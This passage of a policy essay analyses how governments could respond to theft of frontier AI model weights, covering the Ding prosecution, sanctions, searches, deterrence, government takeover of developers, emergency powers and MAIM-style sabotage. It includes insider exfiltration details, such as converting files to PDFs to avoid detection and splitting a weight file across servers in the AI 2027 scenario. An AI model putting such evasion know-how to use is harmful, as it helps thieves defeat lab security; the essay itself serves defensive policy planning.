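| October 19, 2026 | The US sanctions five Chinese companies linked to him | Nearly 34 months |

Ding had begun uploading files to a personal account in May 2022, and over the next year he uploaded more than 1,000. He first pasted their contents into a note-taking program and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Soon after the uploads began, a Chinese company offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan.

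The jury took three hours to convict Ding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The economic espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence insufficient. He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. He said the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

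Prosecutors had about two years, along with his devices and accounts. They could prove what he took but could not satisfy the judge that he took it for a state. An official trying to link a weight theft to a state on the first day is unlikely to have better evidence.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). Ding was sentenced to a year less a day in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The restitution equals about thirteen months of the salary the Chinese company had offered him. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

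The October sanctions required no link to the Chinese state. Under PAIPA, the State Department named Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that those three were listed because of ownership or control. MiraclePlus had put seed money into Zhisuan in return for a stake, which the indictment gives as seven per cent. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) shows that the Treasury imposed five measures on the MiraclePlus funds, the legal minimum. They include freezing the funds' property and barring Americans from making significant investments in them. The Treasury also issued a licence that lets others wind down dealings with some of the companies.

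Beijing protested the next day and promised "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). These sanctions came nearly three years after the discovery, with a jury verdict to support them. The same sanctions in January 2024 might have caught Zhisuan before it found more investors, but the government would have had to name an investment firm before it knew much about what the firm had done.

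### Arrests, devices and money

Parts of the Ding case were urgent. When Google first questioned Ding about some uploads in December 2023, it didn't know about the earlier files and accepted his signed assurance that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a flight out of the country, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight was due to leave. CBS News says he "eventually returned to Newark", the Californian city where agents arrested him, so it would be wrong to conclude that the search kept him in the country.

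The search did secure the devices. A fast portable drive copies about 200 megabytes a second, so duplicating two terabytes of weights takes under three hours. If Ding had had a model on a drive at home, the eight days between Google's discovery and the search would have given him ample time to copy it. A company that suspects an employee of taking weights should call the FBI that day, and agents should aim to search the same night.

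To arrest a suspect, American police need probable cause, which is much less than proof. A prosecutor can start with a short complaint and obtain the indictment later. The main drawback of an early arrest is that federal law generally allows only 30 days after it to obtain the indictment, which can force prosecutors to choose charges before they understand the theft. It therefore makes sense to wait if agents have the suspect's devices and can watch him, unless he is about to board a plane. Customs officers can also search luggage leaving the country, usually without a warrant.

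British police have more time to investigate before they charge anyone. Under the National Security Act 2023, they can arrest people they reasonably suspect of stealing trade secrets for a foreign power and, with a judge's approval, hold them for up to 14 days without charge. After a weight theft, that may be enough time to examine the suspects' devices, but it is a long time to detain an engineer who turns out to be innocent.

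The Bybit thieves laundered at least $160 million, about 11 per cent of what they had taken, within 48 hours, according to CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*. The FBI publicly attributed the theft to North Korea on the fifth day. But a freeze needn't wait for attribution, because an exchange can block a wallet that holds stolen money without knowing who owns it. After a weight theft, the wallet to freeze might hold a buyer's payment to an insider. Freezing it won't bring the weights back, but it may persuade the insider to say who has them.

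Sanctions also freeze money, and they depend more on surprise than on speed. The Treasury gives targets no advance notice because they could empty their accounts. Officials can spend two months preparing a sanction without losing much, but a leak the day before the announcement could let the target move most of the assets. If a suspected company is about to receive a shipment of chips, Commerce can write to the exporter and require a licence for that customer, which stops the shipment without a public listing or an accusation.

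### Whether quick punishment deters

Deterrence is a strong reason to punish someone for the theft eventually, but it doesn't follow that the punishment should come in the first week. Some officials would still want to sanction a suspected state within days, because a thief who goes unpunished may steal again and others may do the same. Just Security makes a version of this argument about distillation, where companies gained a great deal and faced almost no consequences.

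Deterrence depends on the difference that stealing makes. A state that steals faces a penalty *S* with probability *p*. If it holds back and somebody else steals, it may still face the penalty by mistake, with probability *q*. If *d* is how much a delayed penalty counts compared with an immediate one, the deterrent is

$$D = d\cdot S\cdot(p - q)$$

Suppose one of two suspects will steal the weights, and the government always punishes one of the two. If it acts at once and is right 80 per cent of the time, *p* is 0.80 and *q* is 0.20, so the deterrent is 0.60 of the penalty. If it waits three months and is right 95 per cent of the time, the deterrent rises to 0.90 of the penalty. A suspect that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would value the later penalty at about 98 per cent of an immediate one, which lowers the deterrent to 0.88. With these invented figures, waiting makes the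 deterrent nearly 50 per cent stronger, partly because it makes wrongful punishment less likely, and a state that expects to be punished even if innocent has less reason not to steal.

Neither of two past cases suggests that imposing sanctions quickly made much difference, though nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without them. North Korea faced new sanctions 39 days after the Sony attack and, according to the US government, later carried out the WannaCry attack and the Bybit theft. But it was already under heavy sanctions and had little left to lose. The US sanctioned Russia's foreign intelligence service four months after the SolarWinds hack became public, and in late 2023 the service broke into the email of Microsoft's senior leaders.

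The best evidence that penalties can work comes from US pressure on China. The US charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in May 2014 and threatened sanctions in the summer of 2015. That September the two presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye later found that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, and FireEye also credited reforms within the Chinese military. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Any effect the pressure had was slow to come, since the 2014 charges concerned intrusions going back as far as 2006.

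Insiders may respond differently, since they have careers and families and can go to prison. Williams, who sold the exploits to the Russian broker, pleaded guilty in October 2025 and received 87 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager of U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Ding received less than a seventh of that. An engineer considering a theft could infer from the two cases that the FBI may well catch him, but he couldn't predict his sentence. Studies of ordinary crime generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence, which is another reason to put the early effort into logs and searches.

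If the government delays a penalty, it may never impose one. Attention may fade, or an approaching summit may make it inconvenient to accuse the culprit. The government could guard against this by setting a deadline, perhaps 90 days after the theft, to either impose penalties or explain to Congress, in secret if necessary, why it hasn't.

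## Taking control of the robbed firm

A government may also want to take control of the robbed firm, reasoning that a company that lost one model can't be relied on to guard the next. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A government that agrees still has to decide how far to go and how soon.

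Taking control of the company can protect only what the thief hasn't taken yet, mainly newer models, the methods behind them and the evidence. It doesn't bring the stolen copy back, because that copy is on the thief's machines.

### Five degrees of intervention

| Degree | What the government does | What it can achieve after the theft | How easily it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered help | Sends investigators, engineers and intelligence if the company wants them | Finds the intruder sooner | Easily; the visitors leave |
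| Negotiated lockdown | Agrees with the company on security measures and an end date | Closes the routes to newer models | Easily, if the end date holds |
| Binding order on specific systems | Tells the company what it must or mustn't do with named models or machines | The same, when the company won't agree | Fairly easily, though lost business stays lost |
| Government staff in charge of security | Decides who may log in, enter the building or move files | A long defence against a foreign state | With difficulty, once the company depends on them |
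| Seizure or nationalisation | Takes over the management or the ownership | All of the above, plus control of the models | With great difficulty |

Most of the protection available in the first days comes from the first two rows of the table. The company knows which machines hold its newest weights, and an intelligence agency may recognise the intruder's tools. Officials who took over the company that night would have to ask its engineers where everything was.

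### Preventing a second theft

There is a serious case for the government to take control quickly, because the company may be unable to secure its own network. An intruder with administrator rights can create new accounts as fast as the security team deletes old ones, and a thief who is an employee may be on that team.

Revoking every credential at once can do a lot. That means ending open sessions and replacing the keys programs use as well as passwords, since an intruder with a valid login token doesn't need a password. The team should work from clean computers and hand out new logins in person to a short list of people. If the administrators are under suspicion, an outside forensic firm or the FBI can watch them work.

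The short list also helps against insiders, and the company can impose it in an evening. Dean estimates that about 2,000 employees of the leading American developer would have access to important research secrets in 2026, and that up to 1 per cent of them, or 20 people, would be leaking to China. If there were 20 leakers, spread evenly among those employees, and the company limited access to 20 employees, the chance that at least one leaker kept access would be about 18 per cent. These figures are guesses about access to research secrets, not weights, and a spy may well have sought a job that would put him on the list.

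A second argument for control is that the thief may take a newer model next. The company can disconnect the storage that holds its unreleased weights and stop copying them to other data centres. Customers needn't notice, because machines already running a model have its weights in memory. Pausing a training run costs more. With 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each, a 48-hour pause would waste about $14 million, a small share of what a frontier model costs to train.

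The machines that serve customers still need a connection, but it can be slow. A server that generates 10,000 tokens a second sends roughly 40 kilobytes of text, or a third of a megabit, each second. If the company capped each server at one megabit per second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy 100 gigabytes from one server. Images and video need more bandwidth, so the company might have to suspend those features or serve them from separate machines.

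The third argument for taking control is that a publicly traded company may play down a theft to protect its share price, and officials can't respond well without the facts. But they can get the facts without running the company, by demanding records, taking sworn statements and insisting that an independent forensic firm report to them directly. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing auditors inside developers whose systems matter for national security, modeled on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. These auditors would have privileged access to security information, while the company would still run its own systems.

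A government that took over the firm would also have its own reasons to hide bad news, because the next theft would be its failure. It also might not protect the weights better than the firm would. The WannaCry worm, for example, spread with the help of an exploit that had leaked from the National Security Agency.

### If the company refuses

The company can revoke credentials, isolate storage, pause transfers and cap connections within hours, without anyone's permission. It will usually want to, since its newest model is probably its most valuable asset. It is more likely to resist a long pause in training or sales while its competitors carry on.

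Officials could then go to the company's board, or to the cloud provider that hosts its machines. They could threaten to end government contracts. If a transfer is under way and the company won't stop it, a judge can issue a warrant for the particular machine, and a network operator can cut the connection.

The government could also use export controls, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The company considered the weakness minor. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, ordering it to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew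 both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Negotiations began the following Monday (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on June 26 Commerce let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols and releases. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) dates the end of the controls to June 30. The government had compelled a leading developer within hours, without taking over the company, and reversed itself in 18 days.

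The order was also hasty. S&P Global (2026) reports that a senior Commerce official later told Congress that it had gone through no interagency review and that none was required. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question, which gives the user text but not the weights, counts as exporting a model.

The legal basis would be firmer after a weight theft, because Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export control. Commerce could confidentially require the company to get a licence before sending weights to a data centre abroad, and could attach security conditions to it. This requirement would bind the company but not the intruder. It could also bar foreign employees needed to repair the damage, so an order should specify which transfers it stops and exempt the repair team.

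Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the June order's breadth unprecedented and noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official on the president's AI task force, has since vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Such threats may make a company more obedient once officials know about a theft, but they also give it a reason to delay reporting one.

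### The Defense Production Act

Officials who wanted to direct a company would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act of 1950. As of February 2026, Congress had extended the Act's powers through September, so an order issued now would depend on a further renewal.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the Act's main powers. The best-established power lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, which it could use after a theft to get security equipment to the developer sooner. The Act also lets the president require companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. A government lawyer might argue that this covers an order to isolate a data centre. The wording is broad enough to make that argument credible, but presidents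 have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers based on unclear language.

By default, a company may also reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. A developer sells access to a model but not control of its own passwords, so it could easily challenge an order for that control.

The Act's information-gathering power is more useful in the first days. President Biden used it in a 2023 order, since rescinded, to make developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights. Officials could use the same power to demand the facts of a theft. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, and prison would surely concern executives more than the fine.

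In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, though not because of a theft. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of its model. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut ties, or invoke the Act to make it adapt the model, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). That Friday, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools (Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*, 2026), and the Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk.

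Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands Hegseth might have made. Dropping the contract's limits on use would leave the model unchanged, and he thinks the Act's broad wording arguably favours the government on that demand. Forcing the company to retrain the model looks much more like ordering a new product, and might also violate the company's freedom of speech. He expects that a developer facing a formal order would comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it, which can happen within days. The threat may be enough to get the government what it wants before any court rules.

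### Emergency economic powers and the steel mills

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president regulate or block dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. A theft by a foreign intelligence service would probably qualify, but one by an American engineer acting for himself probably wouldn't.

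IEEPA underlies many of the sanctions that could follow a theft, and it is well suited to action against a foreign thief but poorly suited to action against the victim. It would be a stretch to argue that foreign shareholders give foreigners an interest in an American developer's property, because a company's assets belong to the company. The president can confiscate property outright only from foreigners involved in an attack on the US or in armed hostilities against it. The law also bars controls on "informational materials", which might cover an AI model and its answers, according to the Harvard Law Review. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs, which he had based on IEEPA.

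If no statute allows a takeover, the president might claim the power anyway. President Truman did this in April 1952, during the Korean War, when a strike was about to shut down the steel industry. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills, and left their executives to run them for the government. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. The majority held that a president's power to seize property must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes.

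Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the action went against Congress's will. By this reasoning, an order under the export control laws has a much stronger legal basis than a seizure of an AI company that Congress has not authorised.

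Congress has also given seizure less support since then. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A surviving provision of the draft laws lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it covers the supply of goods, not a factory's security. Even if a court found a seizure lawful, the Constitution would require the government to pay for what it took.

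A bill now before Congress would create a narrower power. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026 (Yona, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, 2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). Such an order would have clear legal authority, but it wouldn't stop the thief from running the stolen copy.

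British ministers start with more power. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations to requisition or confiscate property, if the threat is serious and existing law is too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them.

### The aftermath in *AI 2027*

No real case shows what a government would do with a developer that had just lost a frontier model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical one. The scenario is informed guesswork, so it can't prove that any policy would work, but it is detailed enough to help with planning.

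Shortly before the theft, officials show the president options ranging up to full nationalisation for OpenBrain, the scenario's leading developer. His advisers warn that nationalisation would ruin a company that keeps producing valuable technology, and he only adds security requirements to a military contract. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, in under two hours. It uses an insider's credentials and takes about 4 per cent of the file from each of some 25 servers.

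The president still doesn't seize the company. The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team, and their first priority is to prevent further thefts. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario, the government sends such staff to all three leading companies. That makes sense, because the same thief would want the other two companies' models.

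Dean expects that raising the company's security from a level that stops criminals and insiders to one that stops the most capable states would take about 12 months, even as a top government priority. Much of that work involves hardware, buildings and vetting. Two weeks of negotiation over the officials' role would add less than 4 per cent to the schedule, and the company could still narrow its connections and cut its access lists on the first night. Dean also imagines a Chinese spy keeping access to OpenBrain's secrets until August, six months after the government's people arrive.

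Long-term government involvement may well be necessary, since a private company is unlikely to hold off a determined foreign state alone. But unlike a credential reset, it can wait, and officials can use the time to write down who is in charge, what they may see and when they leave.

### Why seizure is hard to undo

The steel companies got their mills back 55 days after Truman seized them. A court could also order officials to return an AI company, but weights are much easier to copy than a mill, and by then officials might have copied them to government machines. Like any victim of weight theft, the company couldn't be sure that every copy was gone.

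The staff may not come back either, since researchers can resign and a competitor will hire them within days. Foreign customers may not return to a service that the American government has run. Officials would also get used to having the model, and agencies that had built their work around it would argue for keeping it.

Governments often keep control of companies longer than they planned. In September 2008 the US took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a temporary rescue, and it still had control more than sixteen years later. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which Washington now owns shares, and describes these stakes as bids for control "without an exit strategy". Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the Act into a general tool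 for economic intervention. Both write as critics of state ownership, but an official who promised to hold an AI company for only a few weeks would still have to explain why this case would be different.

Control of a frontier model is also worth far more to a government than control of a steel mill. Whoever runs the company can use models nobody outside it has seen, decide who else gets them, and retrain them to follow orders they now refuse. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about two such uses, mass surveillance of Americans and AI-controlled weapons.

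Surveillance shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a government wanted to read ten messages a day from each of 100 million people, at 100 tokens a message. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's 2024 estimate, a model could read them all for $500,000 a day. Without the model, the government would need more than 200,000 people, each reading ten messages a minute for eight hours a day, and any one of them could refuse or tell a journalist.

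The unelected chief executive of a private company with the same model also has much of this power. That is a good argument for public oversight of frontier developers, and perhaps someday for public ownership. But a government that seized a developer would remove one of the few parties able to refuse its requests, so the law should specify beforehand who could refuse them instead.

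## Whether a theft justifies emergency powers within hours

A president who has just learned of a theft may want to do more than take over the robbed firm. He might order every hosting company in the country to search its customers' files, detain engineers without charge, or attack the suspected thief's computers. Much of this would need emergency powers, which let an executive act without the usual consent, procedure or delay. The case against using such powers in the first hours has four premises:

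1. Once somebody has copied the weights, no government can reliably recall them.
2. The actions that still depend on speed need only consent or ordinary legal process.
3. The more coercive actions lose little by waiting.
4. Officials who use coercive powers in haste are more likely to make mistakes or abuse them.

If all four are true, a theft alone doesn't justify new coercive powers within hours. Evidence that somebody is about to use the model to make a pathogen might well change the answer. Without new powers, the government would still have warrants, the power of arrest and its armed forces, and Congress could still pass narrow laws before any theft happens.

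### A copy that may still be within reach

Wasil and colleagues agree that nobody can undo the spread of stolen weights. But in the first hours the only copy may still be on a relay server, which is a good reason to freeze that server quickly. An emergency power would add something only if three things were true at once. The copy must still be containable when the government learns of the theft (probability *c*), ordinary requests and warrants must fail (*f*), and the emergency power must succeed where they failed (*w*). The share of thefts in which the power makes the difference is then

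$$G = c \times f \times w$$

With invented figures of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, it would make the difference in 3 of every 100 thefts.

Three per cent of a catastrophe is still a lot. If the stolen model could cause $100 billion of damage, the power would be worth $3 billion per theft on average, far more than a few small hosting companies would lose from mistakes. But this only supports powers that could secure the copy, which are the ones that act on particular machines. Taking over the developer does nothing to a file on somebody else's server, so *w* is zero and the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

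Emergency powers also have to exist before the government learns of the theft. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress took three days to authorise military force and 44 days to pass the Patriot Act. The law professor Adrian Vermeule examines both episodes in his work on emergency lawmaking. In three days, a thief could copy two terabytes off a relay server sixteen times at one gigabit per second. A president could move sooner by claiming a power that Congress hasn't granted, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills, but a hosting company that had refused a request would have good grounds for refusing an unlawful order too.

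### When a company refuses or no judge answers

Many urgent steps depend on someone agreeing to take them. A hosting company whose customers pay for discretion may refuse to suspend a customer's account, and another laboratory may refuse to search its logs because it fears what officials will do with the results. There may also be no judge available to sign a warrant in the middle of the night.

Under American law, officers who have probable cause and reasonably fear that evidence will disappear before a warrant arrives can often secure the evidence while they wait. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), police kept a man from entering his home unaccompanied for about two hours while one of them obtained a warrant to search it for marijuana, and the Supreme Court upheld this by eight votes to one. Keeping a server offline while a judge reads the warrant application is similar, since nobody opens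 the files until the judge agrees. But a defence lawyer would say that disconnecting a business is worse than making a man wait outside, so officials shouldn't count on the comparison.

Surveillance law goes further. In an emergency, the US Attorney General can authorise a wiretap on a suspected foreign agent and apply to a court within the next seven days. A British minister can issue an urgent interception warrant, which a senior judge must then approve or refuse within three working days. These powers are fast and coercive, but they differ from emergency powers because the legislature passed them beforehand, each use has a specific target, and a judge reviews that use within days.

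Search warrants don't cover a laboratory that merely refuses to look for the intruder, because it is a possible victim and there is usually no probable cause to search it. Compelling the laboratory to look would probably gain little, because its own engineers are best able to search its logs and it has the most to lose if they don't. A host in an uncooperative country is a harder problem, but no domestic emergency power would solve it.

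Consent or ordinary process is enough for most urgent actions, but in a few cases a host within reach of the law will refuse to cooperate, and officials with good evidence won't be able to get an order in time. A short statutory hold on a named server would deal with most of these cases.

### Striking at the thief

The case for delaying coercion is weakest for sabotage, because an intelligence agency with access to the thief's machine may lose it within a day. If that machine holds the only stolen copy, deleting that copy would be the only action that could still undo the theft.

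A broader argument for sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no major state will accept a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, because a rival that keeps control of a vastly more capable system can dictate terms to everyone else, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend, so other states can disable the project before it succeeds, and a state that expects this will hold back. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

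"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly serious actions: espionage; covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run; open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants; physical attacks; and wider hostilities. It puts the theft of model weights on the covert sabotage rung. An official could therefore argue that a state that steals weights has already begun to escalate, and that the US should respond before that state can build anything with them.

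But MAIM concerns whole AI projects, which take time. To turn stolen weights into a more capable successor, a state would need months of computing in a large data centre, which it couldn't move overnight. Suppose the stolen model had a 93-day lead that lost value at a steady rate, and an attack would disable the data centre for the same length of time whenever it came. Waiting two weeks to attack would then lose about 15 per cent of the benefit. The loss would be greater if the model could greatly speed up the thief's research, because early progress would compound. Even so, a government would have days or weeks to decide whether to attack, and could use that time to check who the thief is.

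Deleting the only copy is urgent, but officials can rarely know that it is the only one. The attempt would also reveal the agency's access, which it might otherwise have used for months to watch what the thief was doing with the files. If the agency thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that no other copy exists, it may well be wiser to keep watching. If the president decides to act, he doesn't need a new power. He can already order covert action, and can do so orally if time is short, as long as a written order follows within 48 hours.

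The main reason for restraint is the risk of escalation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves say that MAIM works only if each side understands the escalation ladder beforehand, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. A strike on the first night, based on provisional evidence and without a declared policy, would not meet that condition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and is able to sabotage them. A government that has just discovered a theft can see very little of the other side's projects.

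*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that if AI improves surveillance and cyber defence, covert sabotage may stop working and states would have to rely on threatening each other's data centres with missiles. That prospect is some reason to act while covert methods still work, but a much stronger reason not to make attacks on data centres a routine response to theft.

The US hadn't prepared for this choice by July 2026, when *AI Security Priorities* was published. The paper reported that the government had not said what it would do if a state stole model weights, and that no office was responsible for working that out. It recommended a detailed internal policy, largely classified, and a shorter public statement that kept some ambiguity. Researchers could first map the government's legal authorities and study how particular adversaries would interpret each response, but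 all of this work needs to be done before a theft.

### How far to trust the executive

Some legal scholars think the fear of hasty mistakes is exaggerated. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the best-known case for judicial deference in their book *Terror in the Balance*, excerpted in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007). They argued that governments perform no worse in emergencies than at other times, and that judges know less about security than officials do. They concluded that courts should uphold an emergency measure if it has any rational basis. In their model, a sensible government gives up some liberty for security when a threat rises and restores it when the threat recedes.

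Posner and Vermeule answered the usual objections to emergency powers. They argued that officials may panic, but fear can also overcome inertia, and judges panic too. A frightened majority may push the burdens onto a minority, but a majority could equally demand too much liberty. They also found no evidence of a ratchet in American security policy, in which emergency powers persist after the emergency ends. Vermeule has separately denied that emergencies systematically lead legislatures to delegate too much, since some of the same pressures can make them delegate too little.

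This is a serious argument when applied to a theft. Officials may have secret intelligence that a judge isn't equipped to assess, and an official who hesitates for fear of a lawsuit may lose the only copy. But Posner and Vermeule compare emergencies with normal times, while the relevant comparison here is between the third hour and the third week of the same emergency. A government could be as competent in a crisis as in normal times and still know far less on the first night than it will later. Their argument also concerns how courts should review a measure, and a court's deference can't make a useless measure work. Aziz Huq, in the Brennan Center's *Foolish Deference*, doubts that a model of rational actors describes real governments well.

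Posner and Vermeule's claim about ratchets is also hard to reconcile with some of the record. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than forty-five years. Presidents were still citing the 2001 authorisation of force two decades later, against groups that had no part in the September 11 attacks. Posner and Vermeule could answer that the worst domestic measures did end, as when the US closed the camps where it held Japanese Americans during the Second World War. That is fair, but closing the camps didn't give the detainees back the years they had lost. A frontier model would also be more useful to a government after the crisis than an empty camp, so officials would have more reason to keep it.

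Ackerman (2004), a constitutional scholar at Yale, offers a compromise in *The Emergency Constitution*. He accepts that a government needs extraordinary powers after a terrorist attack, to prevent a second one and to reassure the public, but he fears it will be "too strong in the long run". He doesn't expect judges to prevent this, because in 1944 even Hugo Black, one of the Supreme Court's great civil libertarians, upheld the wartime measures against Japanese Americans. Ackerman and his opponents agree that judges usually defer at the height of an emergency, but disagree about whether that is good and what should take the judges' place.

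Ackerman would require Congress to reauthorise emergency powers at fixed intervals with growing supermajorities, as the Yale Law Journal's *Editor's Note* (2004) summarises his proposal. The president could act alone for a week or two, and a simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each further two months would need a larger majority, rising from 60 per cent to 70 and then 80, so eventually a little over a fifth of the members could end it. Part of the inspiration was the Roman Republic, where a consul could appoint a dictator, but not himself, for six months at most. Rome named about ninety dictators in three centuries, and according to Ackerman none overstayed.

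Ackerman's scheme would need changes for a weight theft. He had in mind attacks that everyone sees, whereas a theft may stay secret for weeks. During that time, an open vote in Congress would alert the thief, and there is no public panic to calm. Two months is also far too long for a power meant to keep a server offline until a judge is available. The useful part of the scheme is automatic expiry, which should come within hours or days.

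Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) that people ordinarily both think and act in an emergency, rather than having to choose between them. The Hannah Arendt Center's essay on the book, also titled *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), explains that much of this thinking takes the form of habits learned beforehand. In one of Scarry's examples, a bystander resuscitating someone doesn't stop to debate the method, because others worked it out years ago and the bystander has practised it. In *To paraphrase Dr Johnson*, she says that governments often make spurious claims of emergency to get around normal deliberation.

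Her main concern is nuclear weapons, and an incident from that field supports her. On November 9, 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Following procedure, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. A training scenario had got into the live system. The check took minutes, and it worked because somebody had decided long before who should check what. A weight theft allows more time than a missile attack, so an equivalent check should be possible.

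### Four cases

Suppose a criminal group emails a developer at noon with a few gigabytes of genuine weights and threatens to publish the rest in 24 hours unless it receives $50 million. A day is long enough to get warrants, trace the message and warn the maintainers of exposed software. Negotiators can ask for further proof, which takes up the group's time and may reveal another server. If the group publishes anyway, investigators may still have hours to disconnect the source before anyone has a complete download. An emergency order to block the files at every American internet provider would take time to set up, and users could get around it with an encrypted connection.

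The case for an emergency power is stronger if tests have shown that the stolen model can help a novice make a pathogen. Some firms that synthesise DNA don't screen their orders, and a warning may not make them start. A compulsory two-week hold on unscreened orders would be coercive and urgent, and it would do some good because it doesn't depend on finding the thief. If no existing law allowed such a hold, a theft might justify using an emergency power to impose one. But officials would have known about the model's abilities and the firms that don't screen months before the theft, and could have asked Congress for the power then.

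Officers have much less time if the suspect is an insider at an airport, such as an engineer with a portable drive in his bag and 90 minutes until his flight. If the developer's logs show that his account copied the weight files the night before, officers likely have probable cause to arrest him without a warrant and seize the drive. They can then hold the drive while they get a warrant to search it. If he is leaving the country, customs officers can help, though courts disagree about how much suspicion those officers need to examine a device thoroughly.

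The officers are in a worse position if the evidence is weaker and the flight is domestic. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court held that agents without probable cause had gone too far by keeping a traveller's luggage for 90 minutes. The developer therefore needs to send its logs at once. This may be the most urgent case and may end in an arrest, but it still requires no new power.

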